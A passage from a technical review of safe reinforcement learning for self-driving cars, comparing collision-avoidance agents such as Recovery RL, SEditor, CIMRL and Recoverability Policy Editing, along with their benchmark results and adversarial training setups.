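| Action | Accelerate at 2 m/s² (proposed) | Brake at 4 m/s² (executed) |
| Outcome | Reward of 1.38 | No violation |
| Next situation | 13.6 m/s | 13.6 m/s |

The first record is physically wrong, since accelerating doesn't slow a car down, but it teaches the driving policy what happens when it proposes accelerating with the agent in place. Thananjeyan and colleagues call recording the proposed action this way relabelling. If the buffer held the braking action instead, the driving policy would learn what braking leads to but nothing about its own proposal, and might go on making it. The critic needs the executed action, because a record of acceleration followed by no violation would teach it that accelerating towards a slower car is safe.

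### What the Recovery RL experiments found

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. In four tasks a robot moved around obstacles or through a maze, and in the other two a gripper lifted a block without toppling the objects next to it. They compared Recovery RL with a policy that ignored safety and with five methods that train a single policy under a constraint or a penalty. Four of those five used the same pretrained critic, so the comparison is mostly about how each method used it.

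The researchers scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations, adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next-best method in simulation, and 3 times higher on a physical surgical robot that had to guide its tip around obstacles using camera images. The robot test had only three runs per method and two rivals, the policy that ignored safety and one of the constrained ones.

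The ratio exaggerates small differences when violations are rare. A method with 900 successes and 2 violations scores 300, while one with 950 successes and 5 violations scores 158. The ratio also counts all successes and violations during training, which makes sense for a robot that learns in the real world and can break things. But a driving policy can crash in a simulator without causing damage, so the important measure is how often the agent and policy crash after training.

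The researchers also tested the method on one of the gripper tasks with one part removed at a time. The robot rarely succeeded without relabelling and did much worse without pretraining. Performance dropped much less when the critic and agent stopped learning after pretraining. Reducing the offline data to about 1,000 time steps, a twentieth of the usual amount, made little difference.

In most tasks, the agent was already in control when most violations occurred, including 83% to 86% of those in the basic maze and at least 95% in the simpler gripper task. In these cases, either the critic detected the danger too late or the agent couldn't prevent the violation despite an earlier warning. The researchers counted both as failures of the agent.

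Two exceptions are more relevant to driving because their settings resemble traffic more than a fixed maze does. When a second arm moved through the gripper's workspace, the agent was in control during only 55% of violations, or 27% with a version that planned ahead using a learned model. In the other violations, the critic had failed to hand control to the agent. On the physical robot, this was true of every violation. None of the tests involved a road vehicle.

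### Editing instead of switching

Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, describe a gentler arrangement called SEditor, in which the agent adjusts the driving policy's proposal at every step. If â is the proposal and Δ the agent's edit, both between −1 and 1, the executed action is

a = â + 2Δ, cut off at −1 and 1

Suppose −1 is full braking and 1 is full throttle. If the driving policy proposes 0.5, an edit of −0.1 reduces it to 0.3 and an edit of −0.75 turns it into full braking. Because the edit is doubled before it is added, the agent can turn any proposal into any action. Most proposals are safe, so most edits should be close to zero, which makes the agent's task easier to learn.

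During training, the agent adjusts its edits to maximise

λ Q_c(s, a) − max(0, Q(s, â) − Q(s, a))

Here Q_c is the expected return from avoiding violations, so it is negative when violations are likely, and Q is the expected return from the task. The weight λ rises whenever violations exceed a chosen rate. The second part is the task return that the edit gives up. If changing lanes would avoid a collision with less delay than braking, the agent should learn to change lanes. The agent is therefore trained to preserve progress on the trip as well as to avoid collisions. The driving policy maximises only Q(s, a), the task return after the edit.

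SEditor needs no examples of failure beforehand, so both policies start untrained and have to cause violations to learn from them. Yu and colleagues trained it on 12 tasks in which simulated robots navigate cluttered spaces and on two in a car-racing game. They set a limit of one violation per 2,000 steps. They scored each method by dividing its performance by that of an unconstrained policy, and reduced the score in proportion if violations exceeded the limit. SEditor averaged 1.10, and the best single-policy method averaged 0.67.

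That single policy had a network twice the normal size, so SEditor didn't do better simply because it had two networks. This is close to the comparison needed to settle whether separation helps. SEditor was clearly better on only seven of the 12 navigation tasks and about level on the rest. On the racing track with obstacles, it scored 0.57 against 0.08, but the track had no other traffic.

Yu and colleagues also tried letting the second policy overwrite the proposal completely, but this performed worse on the navigation tasks. They didn't run Recovery RL, which overwrites proposals only when the risk is high, so it remains unclear whether editing is better than switching. How the agent measures the size of its edits also matters. When the researchers replaced the lost task return with the plain distance between the two actions, the navigation results barely changed, but the system learned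 almost nothing on the track with obstacles. On that track, the size of a steering change doesn't reliably show how much progress is lost.

### Trying the idea in traffic

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, put Recovery RL into MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with twice the usual amount of traffic. They compared it with four other methods. Safety Layer corrects each action using a simple estimate of the immediate risk, and the other three train a single policy under a constraint or penalty. An unsafe step is one in which the car collides or is off the road:

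| Method | Success rate | Unsafe steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | 78% | 14.2 |
| Lagrangian (single policy) | 74% | 9.2 |
| Safety Layer | 73% | 12.9 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization (single policy) | 73% | 4.3 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic (single policy) | 68% | 3.3 |

Recovery RL had the most successes, though most of the differences are within the margin of error. It also had the most unsafe steps, over four times as many as the safest method. In a simpler test of keeping a car below a speed limit, Recovery RL broke the limit 187 times per episode, while each single-policy method did so fewer than ten times. These results are nearly the reverse of what Thananjeyan and colleagues found.

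Zhang and colleagues think that errors in the critic were probably the main cause. Their version skipped the pretraining that had proved critical in the earlier experiments. It also let episodes continue after a collision, because ending them made it too hard to learn to drive. And its critic gave much more weight to distant collisions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1, the agent would react to an inevitable collision up to 229 steps away, compared with about 3 to 9 steps in the robot experiments. Thananjeyan and colleagues had warned that a critic with too high a discount factor can no longer distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. The benchmark therefore shows that Recovery RL needs careful adaptation for driving, but it doesn't show that single policies are better. Zhang and colleagues also invented Exact Penalty Optimization, which did well in both tests.

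Two jointly trained policies did much better in the left turn across traffic that Lecerf and colleagues simulated. The main policy and its backup took turns to train, one episode each. The backup received the same rewards as the main policy, minus a penalty for driving at similar speeds:

penalty = 3/(M + 0.1)

where M measures how much the two policies' speeds differ, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 2 if they never overlap. Identical driving would therefore cost 30 points and completely different driving about 1.4, while a crash cost 5. The backup learned to drive more slowly. Nothing in its reward told it to be safer than the main policy, only to be different, and in another setting the different way to drive might be the more dangerous one.

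Both policies trained only with oncoming drivers who ignored the car. In tests that also included drivers who slowed down for it, the main policy alone completed 49.6% of its turns, the backup alone 95.4%, and the pair 100%. The pair took 12.4 steps per successful turn, nearly as few as the main policy alone (12.0) and fewer than the backup alone (14.7).

The perfect result depends on an arbiter that predicted the other drivers' actions using the same two behaviours the simulator gave them. The researchers also didn't try training just one policy with both kinds of driver, so some of the improvement may have been possible without a second policy.

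*CIMRL* (2024), by Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues at the self-driving vehicle company Nuro, brought Recovery RL closest to use on real roads. It also trained the driving policy and the agent at the same time. In this system, a network trained on human driving suggests a set of short trajectories, and the critic estimates the risk of each. The driving policy chooses among those below the risk threshold. If no trajectory is below the threshold, the agent chooses the least risky one.

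Two other changes address problems common in driving. Collisions are rare and may happen long after the mistake that caused them, so each update to the critic carries information about a collision back over many time steps, rather than one as in Recovery RL. The driving policy also discounts a trajectory's value more as its risk rises, so that the policy's choices don't change abruptly at the threshold.

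But the agent can only choose from the trajectories it is given. If the network has learned mostly from calm driving, an emergency swerve may not be among them. The design allows a conventional planner to supply more. Booher and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results in closed-loop simulation and successful transfer to a fleet of real vehicles. Results from a fleet are stronger evidence than results from a robot or a racing game, but crediting them to the agent would also require knowing how the same vehicles perform without it.

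### What has happened since

Several driving papers from 2025 and 2026 keep a separate estimate of risk but use it to improve a single policy. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses safety critics alongside a reward critic to train one policy to cross intersections. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) calculate one update that would make the policy more efficient and another that would make it safer, then combine the two with as little conflict as possible. They report almost no violations in simulated multi-lane traffic.

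In *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), a planner proposes a motion, a collision critic evaluates it, and the planner itself corrects the motion if the risk is too high. Training is meant to produce these corrections early, because correcting only the last step before a collision is too late. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), the policy receives a prediction of its own future violations as an extra input. In tests based on real traffic data, this raised success rates and reduced violations, though the benefit depended on the learning algorithm and the dataset.

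Recent work that uses a separate recovery policy may train that policy first. *SEVI* (2026) trains a robot's recovery policy on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot away from situations where it is close to failing, with 150 demonstrations for each simulated task. The task policy then learns by trial and error while the finished recovery policy protects the robot.

*Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) trained a single policy first to race, which taught it to drift, and then to regain control of a skidding car. Across 294 simulated skids, this policy did better than one trained only to recover. A collision-avoidance agent might therefore benefit from learning to drive before it specialises in emergencies.

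None of these systems trains a driving policy and a separate collision-avoidance agent together. Recent driving research has used Recovery RL's critic more than its second policy. Nuro's 2024 system still appears to be the most advanced jointly trained pair.

### The moving target

The main benefit of simultaneous training is that the agent practises on situations the driving policy creates. Lecerf and colleagues trained their backup with and without episodes that began in situations from the main policy's driving. Including these episodes raised the backup's own success rate from 88.5% to 95.4%, and the combined success rate of the backup and main policy from 89% to 100%.

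The driving policy can benefit too, because the agent lets it explore without constant penalties. Yu and colleagues compared the routes their policies tried at different stages of training. The large single policy soon learned to avoid obstacles, but then stayed in a small area and took a long time to find the goal. With SEditor, the agent redirected dangerous moves, so the robot kept exploring the gaps between obstacles.

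Training the two together is difficult because each policy is part of the other's environment. Suppose an agent has learned to brake 14.8 metres from a stationary obstacle, which was just enough to stop from 50 km/h in the earlier example. If the driving policy then learns to approach at 60 km/h, the same response leads to an impact at about 35 km/h. The agent can learn to brake earlier, but it needs experience at the new speed, and the driving policy may have changed again by the time the agent adapts. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the same action in the same situation has the same range of outcomes throughout training. This assumption fails when both policies are learning, and researchers call this the moving-target problem.

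Relabelling makes the problem worse. In the example of the slower car, the driving policy's buffer recorded that a proposal to accelerate led to a speed of 13.6 m/s. If the agent later learns to ease off gently instead of braking, that record becomes wrong, but it may stay in the buffer, which holds up to a million time steps. The agent's record remains correct because braking at 4 m/s² has the same immediate effect as before.

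SEditor avoids this difficulty by storing the executed action and using the current agent to work out how it would edit a new proposal. But its estimates of future return still depend on how both policies will behave, and both are changing. Yu and colleagues say that even a driving policy that already performs well can't stay frozen while the agent learns, because the best proposals change with the agent's edits.

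In the left-turn experiment, the backup made little progress during roughly the first 50,000 training steps because its penalty depended on the main policy's recent driving, which varied widely at first. Lecerf and colleagues didn't test other schedules, such as training the main policy first.

One remedy is to change only one policy at a time. SafeDAgger does this by retraining its two networks in turn, though its fallback driver never changes, which makes the problem much easier. Another is to freeze the agent after pretraining. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that the task policy then learns in an environment with fixed rules, so the standard theory of reinforcement learning applies again. Their gripper experiment suggests that freezing the agent reduces performance only slightly. The reduction might be larger in traffic, because a driving policy that is still learning can create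 emergencies that the pretraining examples didn't include, and a frozen agent can't learn to handle them.

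## Can the agent be trained for a driving policy that already exists?

Developers can avoid the moving-target problem of joint training by freezing the driving policy and training only the collision-avoidance agent. The agent then trains on the situations that this policy gets into. This suits a developer who already has a policy that drives well, because retraining it for safety would be expensive and might make it drive worse.

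### What retraining can cost

*CaRL* (2025) describes a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning on 500 million samples in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. At ten samples a second, that is about 19 months of nonstop driving. Policies that drive from camera images require more computation per sample, because the simulator also has to reconstruct the scene and generate the images (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

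More training can also do harm. The driving model in *MindDrive* (2025) performed best after two rounds of reinforcement learning. With further rounds, its success rate fell from 55% to 45%. The researchers attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on recent experience loses what it learned earlier. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in driving models that start with general knowledge of images and language. Fine-tuning them on driving data eroded that knowledge, which was the reason for using such models.

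### The feasible set and the recoverable set

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, designed an agent that leaves the driving policy's parameters unchanged. Its only task is to bring the vehicle back to a situation the driving policy can handle. Their method, Recoverability Policy Editing, uses two sets of situations. The feasible set contains the situations from which the frozen driving policy never crashes on its own. The recoverable set contains every situation outside the feasible set from which some other sequence of actions leads safely back into it in a finite time.

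Suppose a frozen policy brakes for stationary obstacles at 4 m/s², although the vehicle can brake at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h, and ignoring delays, the policy needs 24.1 metres to stop, so it can handle any obstacle beyond that distance. With full braking, the vehicle needs 12.1 metres. Distances between 12.1 and 24.1 metres are therefore recoverable. At 18 metres, the agent only has to brake at 8 m/s² for just over half a second. This slows the vehicle to 35 km/h with 11.9 metres left, which is enough for the driving policy to stop it.

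In some situations outside both sets, the car can still be kept safe. Guan and Li illustrate this with a simulated highway that has an on-ramp and a construction zone. Their frozen policy keeps the car centred when it is near the middle of the main road but steers it away from the centre everywhere else. On parts of the ramp, a different policy could keep the car safe indefinitely but couldn't get it back to the middle of the main road. The agent doesn't learn to help there, although an agent whose only goal was to prevent collisions would.

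### Working backwards from failure

The method finds the feasible set by starting with every situation except the unsafe ones, where the vehicle has collided or left the drivable area. Each update then removes the situations from which the frozen policy's next action leads to one that is unsafe or that an earlier update removed. After *k* updates, the remaining situations are those in which the policy stays safe for at least *k* steps. In the example, the policy on its own would hit the obstacle 18 metres away after 1.7 seconds, so at ten steps a second, the eighteenth update removes that situation. The updates continue until the set stops shrinking.

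The recoverable set grows outwards from the feasible set in a similar way. Each situation *s* has a recoverability G(s):

- G(s) = 1 if *s* is in the feasible set
- G(s) = 0 if *s* is unsafe
- G(s) = β × the highest G(s′) that any action can reach, in all other cases

Here s′ is the next situation and β is a discount factor just below 1. A situation *n* steps from the feasible set therefore has a recoverability of βⁿ, and one with no safe way back has a recoverability of 0. With β = 0.99, the vehicle 18 metres from the obstacle needs six steps to return to the feasible set, so its recoverability is 0.94. An agent that always chooses the action leading to the highest G returns to the feasible set as quickly as possible.

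Real traffic has too many situations to list, so Guan and Li train neural networks to estimate both quantities. They let the frozen policy drive in simulation. If a run ends without a failure, they label every situation in it 1. If the run fails, they label every situation up to the failure 0. The feasibility network learns to predict these labels. The recoverability network starts as a copy of the feasibility network and then learns from attempts to return to the feasible set. The agent learns from the same attempts by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for returning and nothing for comfort or progress.

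### The gated correction

The vehicle carries out the trajectory

π(s) + g(s)δ(s)

where π(s) is the frozen policy's proposal, δ(s) is the agent's correction and g(s) is a gate that is either 0 or 1. The correction moves points on the trajectory forwards, backwards or sideways over the next two seconds and fades out before the third. When the gate is closed, g(s) is 0 and the vehicle follows the original proposal exactly. SEditor, by contrast, can edit every action.

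The gate opens when estimated feasibility is below 0.3 and estimated recoverability is at least 0.1. It closes when estimated feasibility rises above 0.9, and otherwise stays as it was. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 prevents rapid switching, and the agent returns control only when the driving policy seems able to stay safe by itself.

The recoverability threshold of 0.1 is lenient. If the estimates were exact and β were 0.99, a value of 0.1 would correspond to a return that takes 229 steps, or 23 seconds. In practice, a low estimate more likely means that the return may fail. The agent will therefore attempt a return even when its chances are poor, which is reasonable if the driving policy would probably crash anyway. Below 0.1, the gate stays closed and the driving policy keeps control. Unlike Porav and Newman's agent, the method has no provision for softening an unavoidable impact.

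*VITAL* (2026) limits corrections without such a gate. Its correction has a maximum size, and training pulls it towards zero in scenes that the frozen policy already handles well. A correction of zero reproduces the original plan exactly, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that other corrections are safe.

### Avoiding a crash by accelerating

In one of Guan and Li's test scenarios, the vehicle approaches a red light at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). A car from the side moves towards the main road, then stops to let the vehicle pass. The frozen policy keeps slowing down for the light. At 11.3 seconds, the side car starts moving again. The policy brakes harder, but this leaves the vehicle in the side car's path, and they collide at 14.1 seconds.

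Estimated feasibility fell below 0.3 at 9.0 seconds, five seconds before that crash. When the agent is present, the gate opens then and the agent accelerates for 0.9 seconds. It accelerates again from 11.4 to 12.3 seconds, after the side car has started moving, and intervenes a third time from 12.9 to 13.2 seconds, for a total of 2.1 seconds. It raises the speed from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s, moves the vehicle slightly to the left and gets it past the side car with 53 centimetres to spare.

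Guan and Li then removed one intervention at a time. The vehicle crashed when either of the first two was missing. It still got through without the third, but with a gap of 45 centimetres. An agent that could only brake would have been useless here, because the driving policy's mistake was to brake.

Training counts only collisions and departures from the drivable area as failures, so the agent has no incentive to obey traffic lights. If it accelerates towards a red light, it relies on the driving policy to stop after the gate closes.

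### Results on 1,708 scenarios

Guan and Li tested the agent on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, many of them rare or hazardous. They also retrained all the parameters of the original policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same training scenarios:

| | Original policy | Original policy with agent | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired | – | 117 of 244 (48.0%) | 111 of 244 (45.5%) |
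| Safe scenarios that stayed safe | 1,464 of 1,464 | 1,451 of 1,464 (99.1%) | 871 of 1,464 (59.5%) |
| Total unsafe scenarios | 244 | 140 | 726 |

Both methods repaired about the same number of scenarios, but retraining created 593 new failures and the agent created 13. Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, which falls to 43% when the new failures are included. In scenarios that were already safe, the agent changed the average scores for comfort, efficiency and compliance by less than half a point out of 100.

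The agent intervened in 202 of the 244 originally unsafe scenarios (82.79%). In the other 42, the original policy drove the whole way and presumably failed as before. Of the 202 scenarios where the agent intervened, 85 still ended in failure. Better detection alone would therefore fix at most the 42 missed scenarios, about a third of the 127 remaining failures.

The agent intervened in 85 (5.81%) of the originally safe scenarios, intervening 1.19% of the time. These interventions were all false, and 13 of the 85 scenarios became unsafe.

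This matters more on ordinary roads, where nearly every situation is safe. At the rates in this test, the agent would cause more failures than it prevented if the driving policy alone failed in fewer than about 1.8% of scenarios. The policy alone failed in 14% of the test scenarios. False interventions would probably also be rarer in easier traffic, but a developer would have to measure that before using the agent there.

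### Is retraining really so harmful?

The retrained policy in this comparison had an unusually hard task because it trained only on scenarios in which the original policy had driven unsafely, so nothing in its training reinforced normal driving. Guan and Li mention several techniques that limit forgetting, including adding the original training objective, but didn't include them in the comparison.

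Those techniques can help a lot. Liu and colleagues refined a driving model by concentrating on the hardest 1% of its training cases. They tested four versions on a benchmark with replayed traffic, where higher scores are better:

| Version | Collision avoidance | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.1 | 81.8 | 87.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 99.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 |
| Reinforcement learning and imitation of human driving | 98.7 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
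| The same, with corrections switched on selectively | 99.0 | 86.8 | 91.6 |

Reinforcement learning alone made the model safer but too cautious. When it was also trained to imitate human driving, it made better progress than the original model and still scored higher on collision avoidance. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides another reason to doubt that heavy forgetting is inevitable. In language models and robots, reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts preserved earlier skills better than training on fixed examples did, because it changed the model's behaviour less.

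The last row of the table, however, supports Guan and Li's approach. Liu and colleagues froze the original model and applied learned corrections only in situations that resembled the hard cases. This worked better than always applying them. Their method aims to improve driving in general, not only to prevent collisions, but the result suggests that selective correction can outperform even careful retraining. Guan and Li's figure of 59.5% is therefore better evidence about careless retraining than about retraining in general.

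### What the safety guarantee covers

Guan and Li prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in either the feasible set or the recoverable set. The proof assumes that each action in a given situation has exactly one outcome, and that both sets and the best correction are known exactly. Given this, the result follows almost directly from the definitions, because a vehicle in the recoverable set has a safe way back and the agent takes it. They also prove a more useful result, that the backward updates find the whole recoverable set and the fastest way back.

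The tested system doesn't meet these conditions. Other drivers can respond to the same action in different ways. The feasibility labels cover only the length of a simulation, so a situation gets a 1 even if a crash would have happened a second after the simulation ended. The sets and the correction are all learned, and the networks can be wrong.

With exact sets and a perfect correction, the agent would never make a safe scenario unsafe, so the 13 new failures confirm that the sets, the correction or both were flawed. The 127 remaining failures are harder to interpret because some may have been unrecoverable from the start, and Guan and Li don't separate those from failures of the agent. They also don't name the driving model, which makes this hard for others to check.

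### What replayed traffic leaves out

In the side-vehicle scenario, the other road users repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react to the vehicle. Guan and Li don't say whether this was also true of the other scenarios. *Closing the Loop* (2025) explains that nuPlan can either replay other traffic from recordings or control it with a driver model.

Replay may have created the side-vehicle crash. In the recording, the side driver may have pulled out because the original car had already gone past. The frozen policy drove more slowly, so its car could still have been in the way when the replayed vehicle pulled out. A real driver would probably have seen the car and waited. If so, the agent succeeded by accelerating to catch up with the original car's position, which it would not need to do on the road. A real driver might also react to the acceleration by stopping halfway across the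 lane, which would make the manoeuvre more dangerous.

nuPlan's usual driver model wouldn't settle the matter. It mainly reacts to the vehicle directly ahead, and Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, show a junction at which a car using it forces its way through without regard for the test vehicle. In the same place, their own model, which learned from recorded traffic, gives way.

The choice of traffic model can change which planner scores higher. Peng and colleagues found that, on a set of difficult scenarios, a rule-based planner scored 75 points and a learned one 69 with the usual driver model. With their learned traffic, the rule-based planner scored 67 and the learned one 76. Guan and Li's agent could therefore do considerably better or worse in traffic that reacts realistically.

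### An earlier agent that simulates the policy it protects

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, had already built an agent that estimates the risk of the particular policy it protects. It uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of a network trained beforehand. The search simulates many possible futures, focusing on the promising ones.

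Every 0.75 seconds, the agent simulates 1,200 futures of up to nine seconds each. It first uses the surrounding drivers' recent movements to estimate how aggressively they drive. It then tries the driving policy's action in simulation, assuming at first that the policy will keep driving. It explores braking, coasting, accelerating and changing lanes only if that action looks risky.

Each safe step in a simulated future earns 5 points, and steps after a collision earn nothing. With the discount factor of 0.95, a future without a collision scores about 46 points. The agent intervenes only if another action scores at least 1 point more than the driving policy's and the gap to the car ahead is shorter than the minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). If the other action is perfectly safe, a 2% chance of an immediate crash is enough to create the 1-point difference, but a crash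 nine seconds away needs a probability of about 35%.

Cao and colleagues tested the agent with two driving policies on a simulated highway full of aggressive drivers. They ran 15,000 simulations of up to 30 seconds for each combination and compared it with an RSS rule that brakes and a worst-case rule that can also change lanes. The collision rates below come from their counts and distances:

| Driving policy and emergency manoeuvres | Agent | Collisions per 1,000 km | Interventions per 1,000 km |
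|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following, braking only | RSS rule | 8.5 | 92.6 |
| | Cao and colleagues | 7.5 | 58.3 |
| Car-following, braking and lane changes | Worst-case rule | 9.2 | 96.3 |
| | Cao and colleagues | 6.0 | 51.0 |
| Human-like, braking and lane changes | Worst-case rule | 14.4 | 167.7 |
| | Cao and colleagues | 10.6 | 80.5 |

The agent intervened between 37% and 52% less often than the rules. It also had fewer collisions, although the difference in the first pair, 54 collisions versus 61, could easily be chance. Every run included one of the three agents, so the results don't show how often the driving policies would have crashed without one. The search had an advantage because it predicted other drivers with the same kind of model that controlled them in the test.

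### After the driving policy is updated

According to Cao and colleagues, a vehicle with their agent can change its driving policy at any time, because the search simulates whichever policy is installed and bases its risk estimates on that simulation. This works well for the simple formulas they used as policies. But a search with 1,200 futures of 12 steps each may have to run the policy more than 14,000 times for a single decision. A large neural network would probably be too slow for that, and one that drives from camera images would also need artificial images of every simulated situation.

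Guan and Li's agent needs only a few network calculations per decision, but it has to be fitted to one version of the driving policy. After an update, the feasibility labels are out of date because they were made for the old policy. The feasibility network also takes the driving model's internal features as input, and retraining can change what those features represent. Developers therefore have to simulate the new policy and retrain the feasibility network, then the recoverability network and the correction. They should also check the gate thresholds and repeat the tests. Starting from the old networks might shorten training, but Guan and Li didn't test their method on an updated policy.

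In the braking example, suppose an update makes the driving policy smoother, so it brakes at only 3 m/s². The old agent still returns control at 35 km/h with 11.9 metres left, which used to be enough to stop, but the new policy hits the obstacle at about 18 km/h. If the update instead makes the policy brake at 6 m/s², it can stop by itself from 16.1 metres, and the old agent will intervene unnecessarily at any distance between 16.1 and 24.1 metres.

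An agent that ignores the driving policy avoids most of this work. A distance rule needs no retraining, although it causes more false interventions. The safety filter in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lies in between. It protects frozen policies for adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The filter predicts the result of each action, compares past predictions with what happened, and widens its safety margin when the errors are large. It kept 94.3% of test episodes safe, about 20 percentage points more than a filter without this adjustment, and corrected fewer actions. The margins depend mainly on how well the filter predicts the vehicle's motion, so a policy update might affect them less than it would affect Guan and Li's networks. A new policy could still take the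 vehicle into situations where the predictions are worse, and the margins would take time to widen.

Guan and Li also trained their agent on scenarios where the original policy had failed. An updated policy may handle those scenarios and fail in others, so developers would have to search for its failures again before retraining the agent.

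## Where do the near-collisions to learn from come from?

A collision-avoidance agent acts only in situations that ordinary driving seldom produces. Suppose a driving policy gets into a near-collision once every 1,000 km and each one lasts three seconds. At ten samples a second, collecting a million samples would take about 33 million kilometres of driving. If developers made the policy ten times safer, it would take about 333 million. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports that training often takes several million samples that include collisions.

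Developers can therefore use recordings of real crashes and near-misses, script hazards in a simulator, train simulated road users to cause collisions, or let the agent practise on real hardware with a last-resort brake as backup.

### Recorded crashes and scripted hazards

Recordings of real driving show which mistakes people make and how often they make them. Waymo, for example, draws some of its collision-avoidance tests from human crash data. But a recording contains only one response to each danger. If the driver braked and crashed, the agent can't learn from the recording whether swerving would have worked. Engineers can try the swerve in a simulator, but the replayed road users won't react to it. Engineers who search recordings for hard braking will also overlook cases where nobody noticed the danger and the cars missed each other by luck. Recovery RL instead got its examples by causing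 failures on purpose, which is cheap with a robot gripper but not with a car.

Engineers can script a hazard and repeat it thousands of times with different speeds and gaps. Dong, Chen and Labi (2021), in *Addressing crash-imminent situations caused by human driven vehicle errors*, turned to simulation because datasets of human driving contain few dangerous cases. In their main scenario, a car pulls out to overtake and cuts into the automated vehicle in its blind spot. Another car follows close behind, so braking hard would cause a rear-end collision. One of the researchers drove the overtaking car with a gaming steering wheel. Without evasive action, every run ended in a crash.

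Their system used simulated driving to learn how each vehicle moves. Twenty times a second, it compared up to 30 random sequences of braking, accelerating and steering, and carried out the first action of the least risky one. With good settings, it avoided at least 85% of the crashes. But the researchers ran each setting only 20 times, and 17 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate from 62% to 97%.

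The system did best when it planned only 0.15 seconds ahead. Dong and colleagues explain that the crash came too soon for longer plans to help, and that prediction errors grew with time. Such a short horizon suits a car cutting in at close range, but might not suit a queue of stopped traffic, which the agent has to notice several seconds ahead. A learned agent could also memorise the scenario. If the other car always came from the left, for instance, the agent might learn to swerve right whenever it was in danger. Dong and colleagues included a mirror-image version of their scenario, but say the system still needs testing on other kinds of crash.

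### Training another driver to cause the crash

An adversary is a learner that earns reward for causing the collision, so it can find hazards that no scriptwriter thought of. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrate the conflict with two rewards. At each step, a car on a racetrack might receive

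v cos θ − v sin θ − v|p| − Cη

where *v* is its speed, θ is its angle to the track and *p* is its distance from the centre line. The value of η is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, and C is the collision penalty. The adversary receives

200η − d

where *d* is its distance from the car it is attacking. A collision costs the first driver C points and earns the second one 200.

Behzadan and Munir trained adversaries against two cars in a racing simulator, one driven by a policy trained with reinforcement learning and the other by a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model. Averaged over 100 runs, the adversary took 51 seconds to hit the learned driver and 22 seconds to hit the conventional one. It also needed more training to succeed against the learned driver, about 890 episodes compared with 470.

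The learned driver was therefore harder to hit, but the adversary earned more total reward against it than against the other car (15,400 points compared with 13,900). Since a step is worth at most 200 points, both totals imply at least about 70 steps in collision per run, which suggests that the adversary kept ramming its target. Real drivers very rarely do that. The two cars also differed in ways other than collision avoidance, so the benchmark compares whole driving systems. Behzadan and Munir trained only the adversary and suggested training the defender alongside it next.

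### Why the attacker needs limits

If the attacker and the agent both train, an attacker without limits can ruin the agent's training. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h with another car directly alongside, 1.5 metres away. The attacker steers that car towards the vehicle, accelerating sideways at 1 m/s² and keeping its forward speed, so it closes the gap in 1.73 seconds. If the agent brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, the vehicle has dropped back 9.4 metres by then, and the other car crosses in front of it.

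If the attacker can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it closes the gap in 0.77 seconds, by which time the vehicle has dropped back only 1.3 metres, less than a car's length. If the attacker can also match the vehicle's braking, slowing down never helps. An attacker with no limits can follow the vehicle through any manoeuvre and hit it. If the reward depends only on whether a collision occurred, every action then scores the same, and the agent has nothing to learn from.

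Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, build a limit into the game. Their attacker doesn't drive another car. It disturbs the motion of the agent's own small race car by up to a fixed amount, which represents outside forces and errors in the simulator. The value of a situation *s* is

V(s) = max over a of min over d of min{m(s), V(s′)}

Here *a* is the agent's action, *d* is now the attacker's disturbance, and s′ is the resulting situation. The margin m(s) measures how far the car is from a collision or another failure, and it is negative once the car has failed. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the agent can guarantee against the worst disturbance allowed. If V(s) is zero or more, the agent can stay safe. Raising the attacker's limit can only lower V(s), so fewer situations count as safe.

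The safety policy first trains without an attacker. It is then held fixed while an attacker learns to defeat it, and after that both learn together. The attacker's network updates more often, so that the safety policy always faces something close to its worst opponent. Hsu and colleagues also keep a leaderboard of past attackers and draw an opponent from it for each episode, which discourages the safety policy from specialising against the latest attacker and getting worse against earlier ones.

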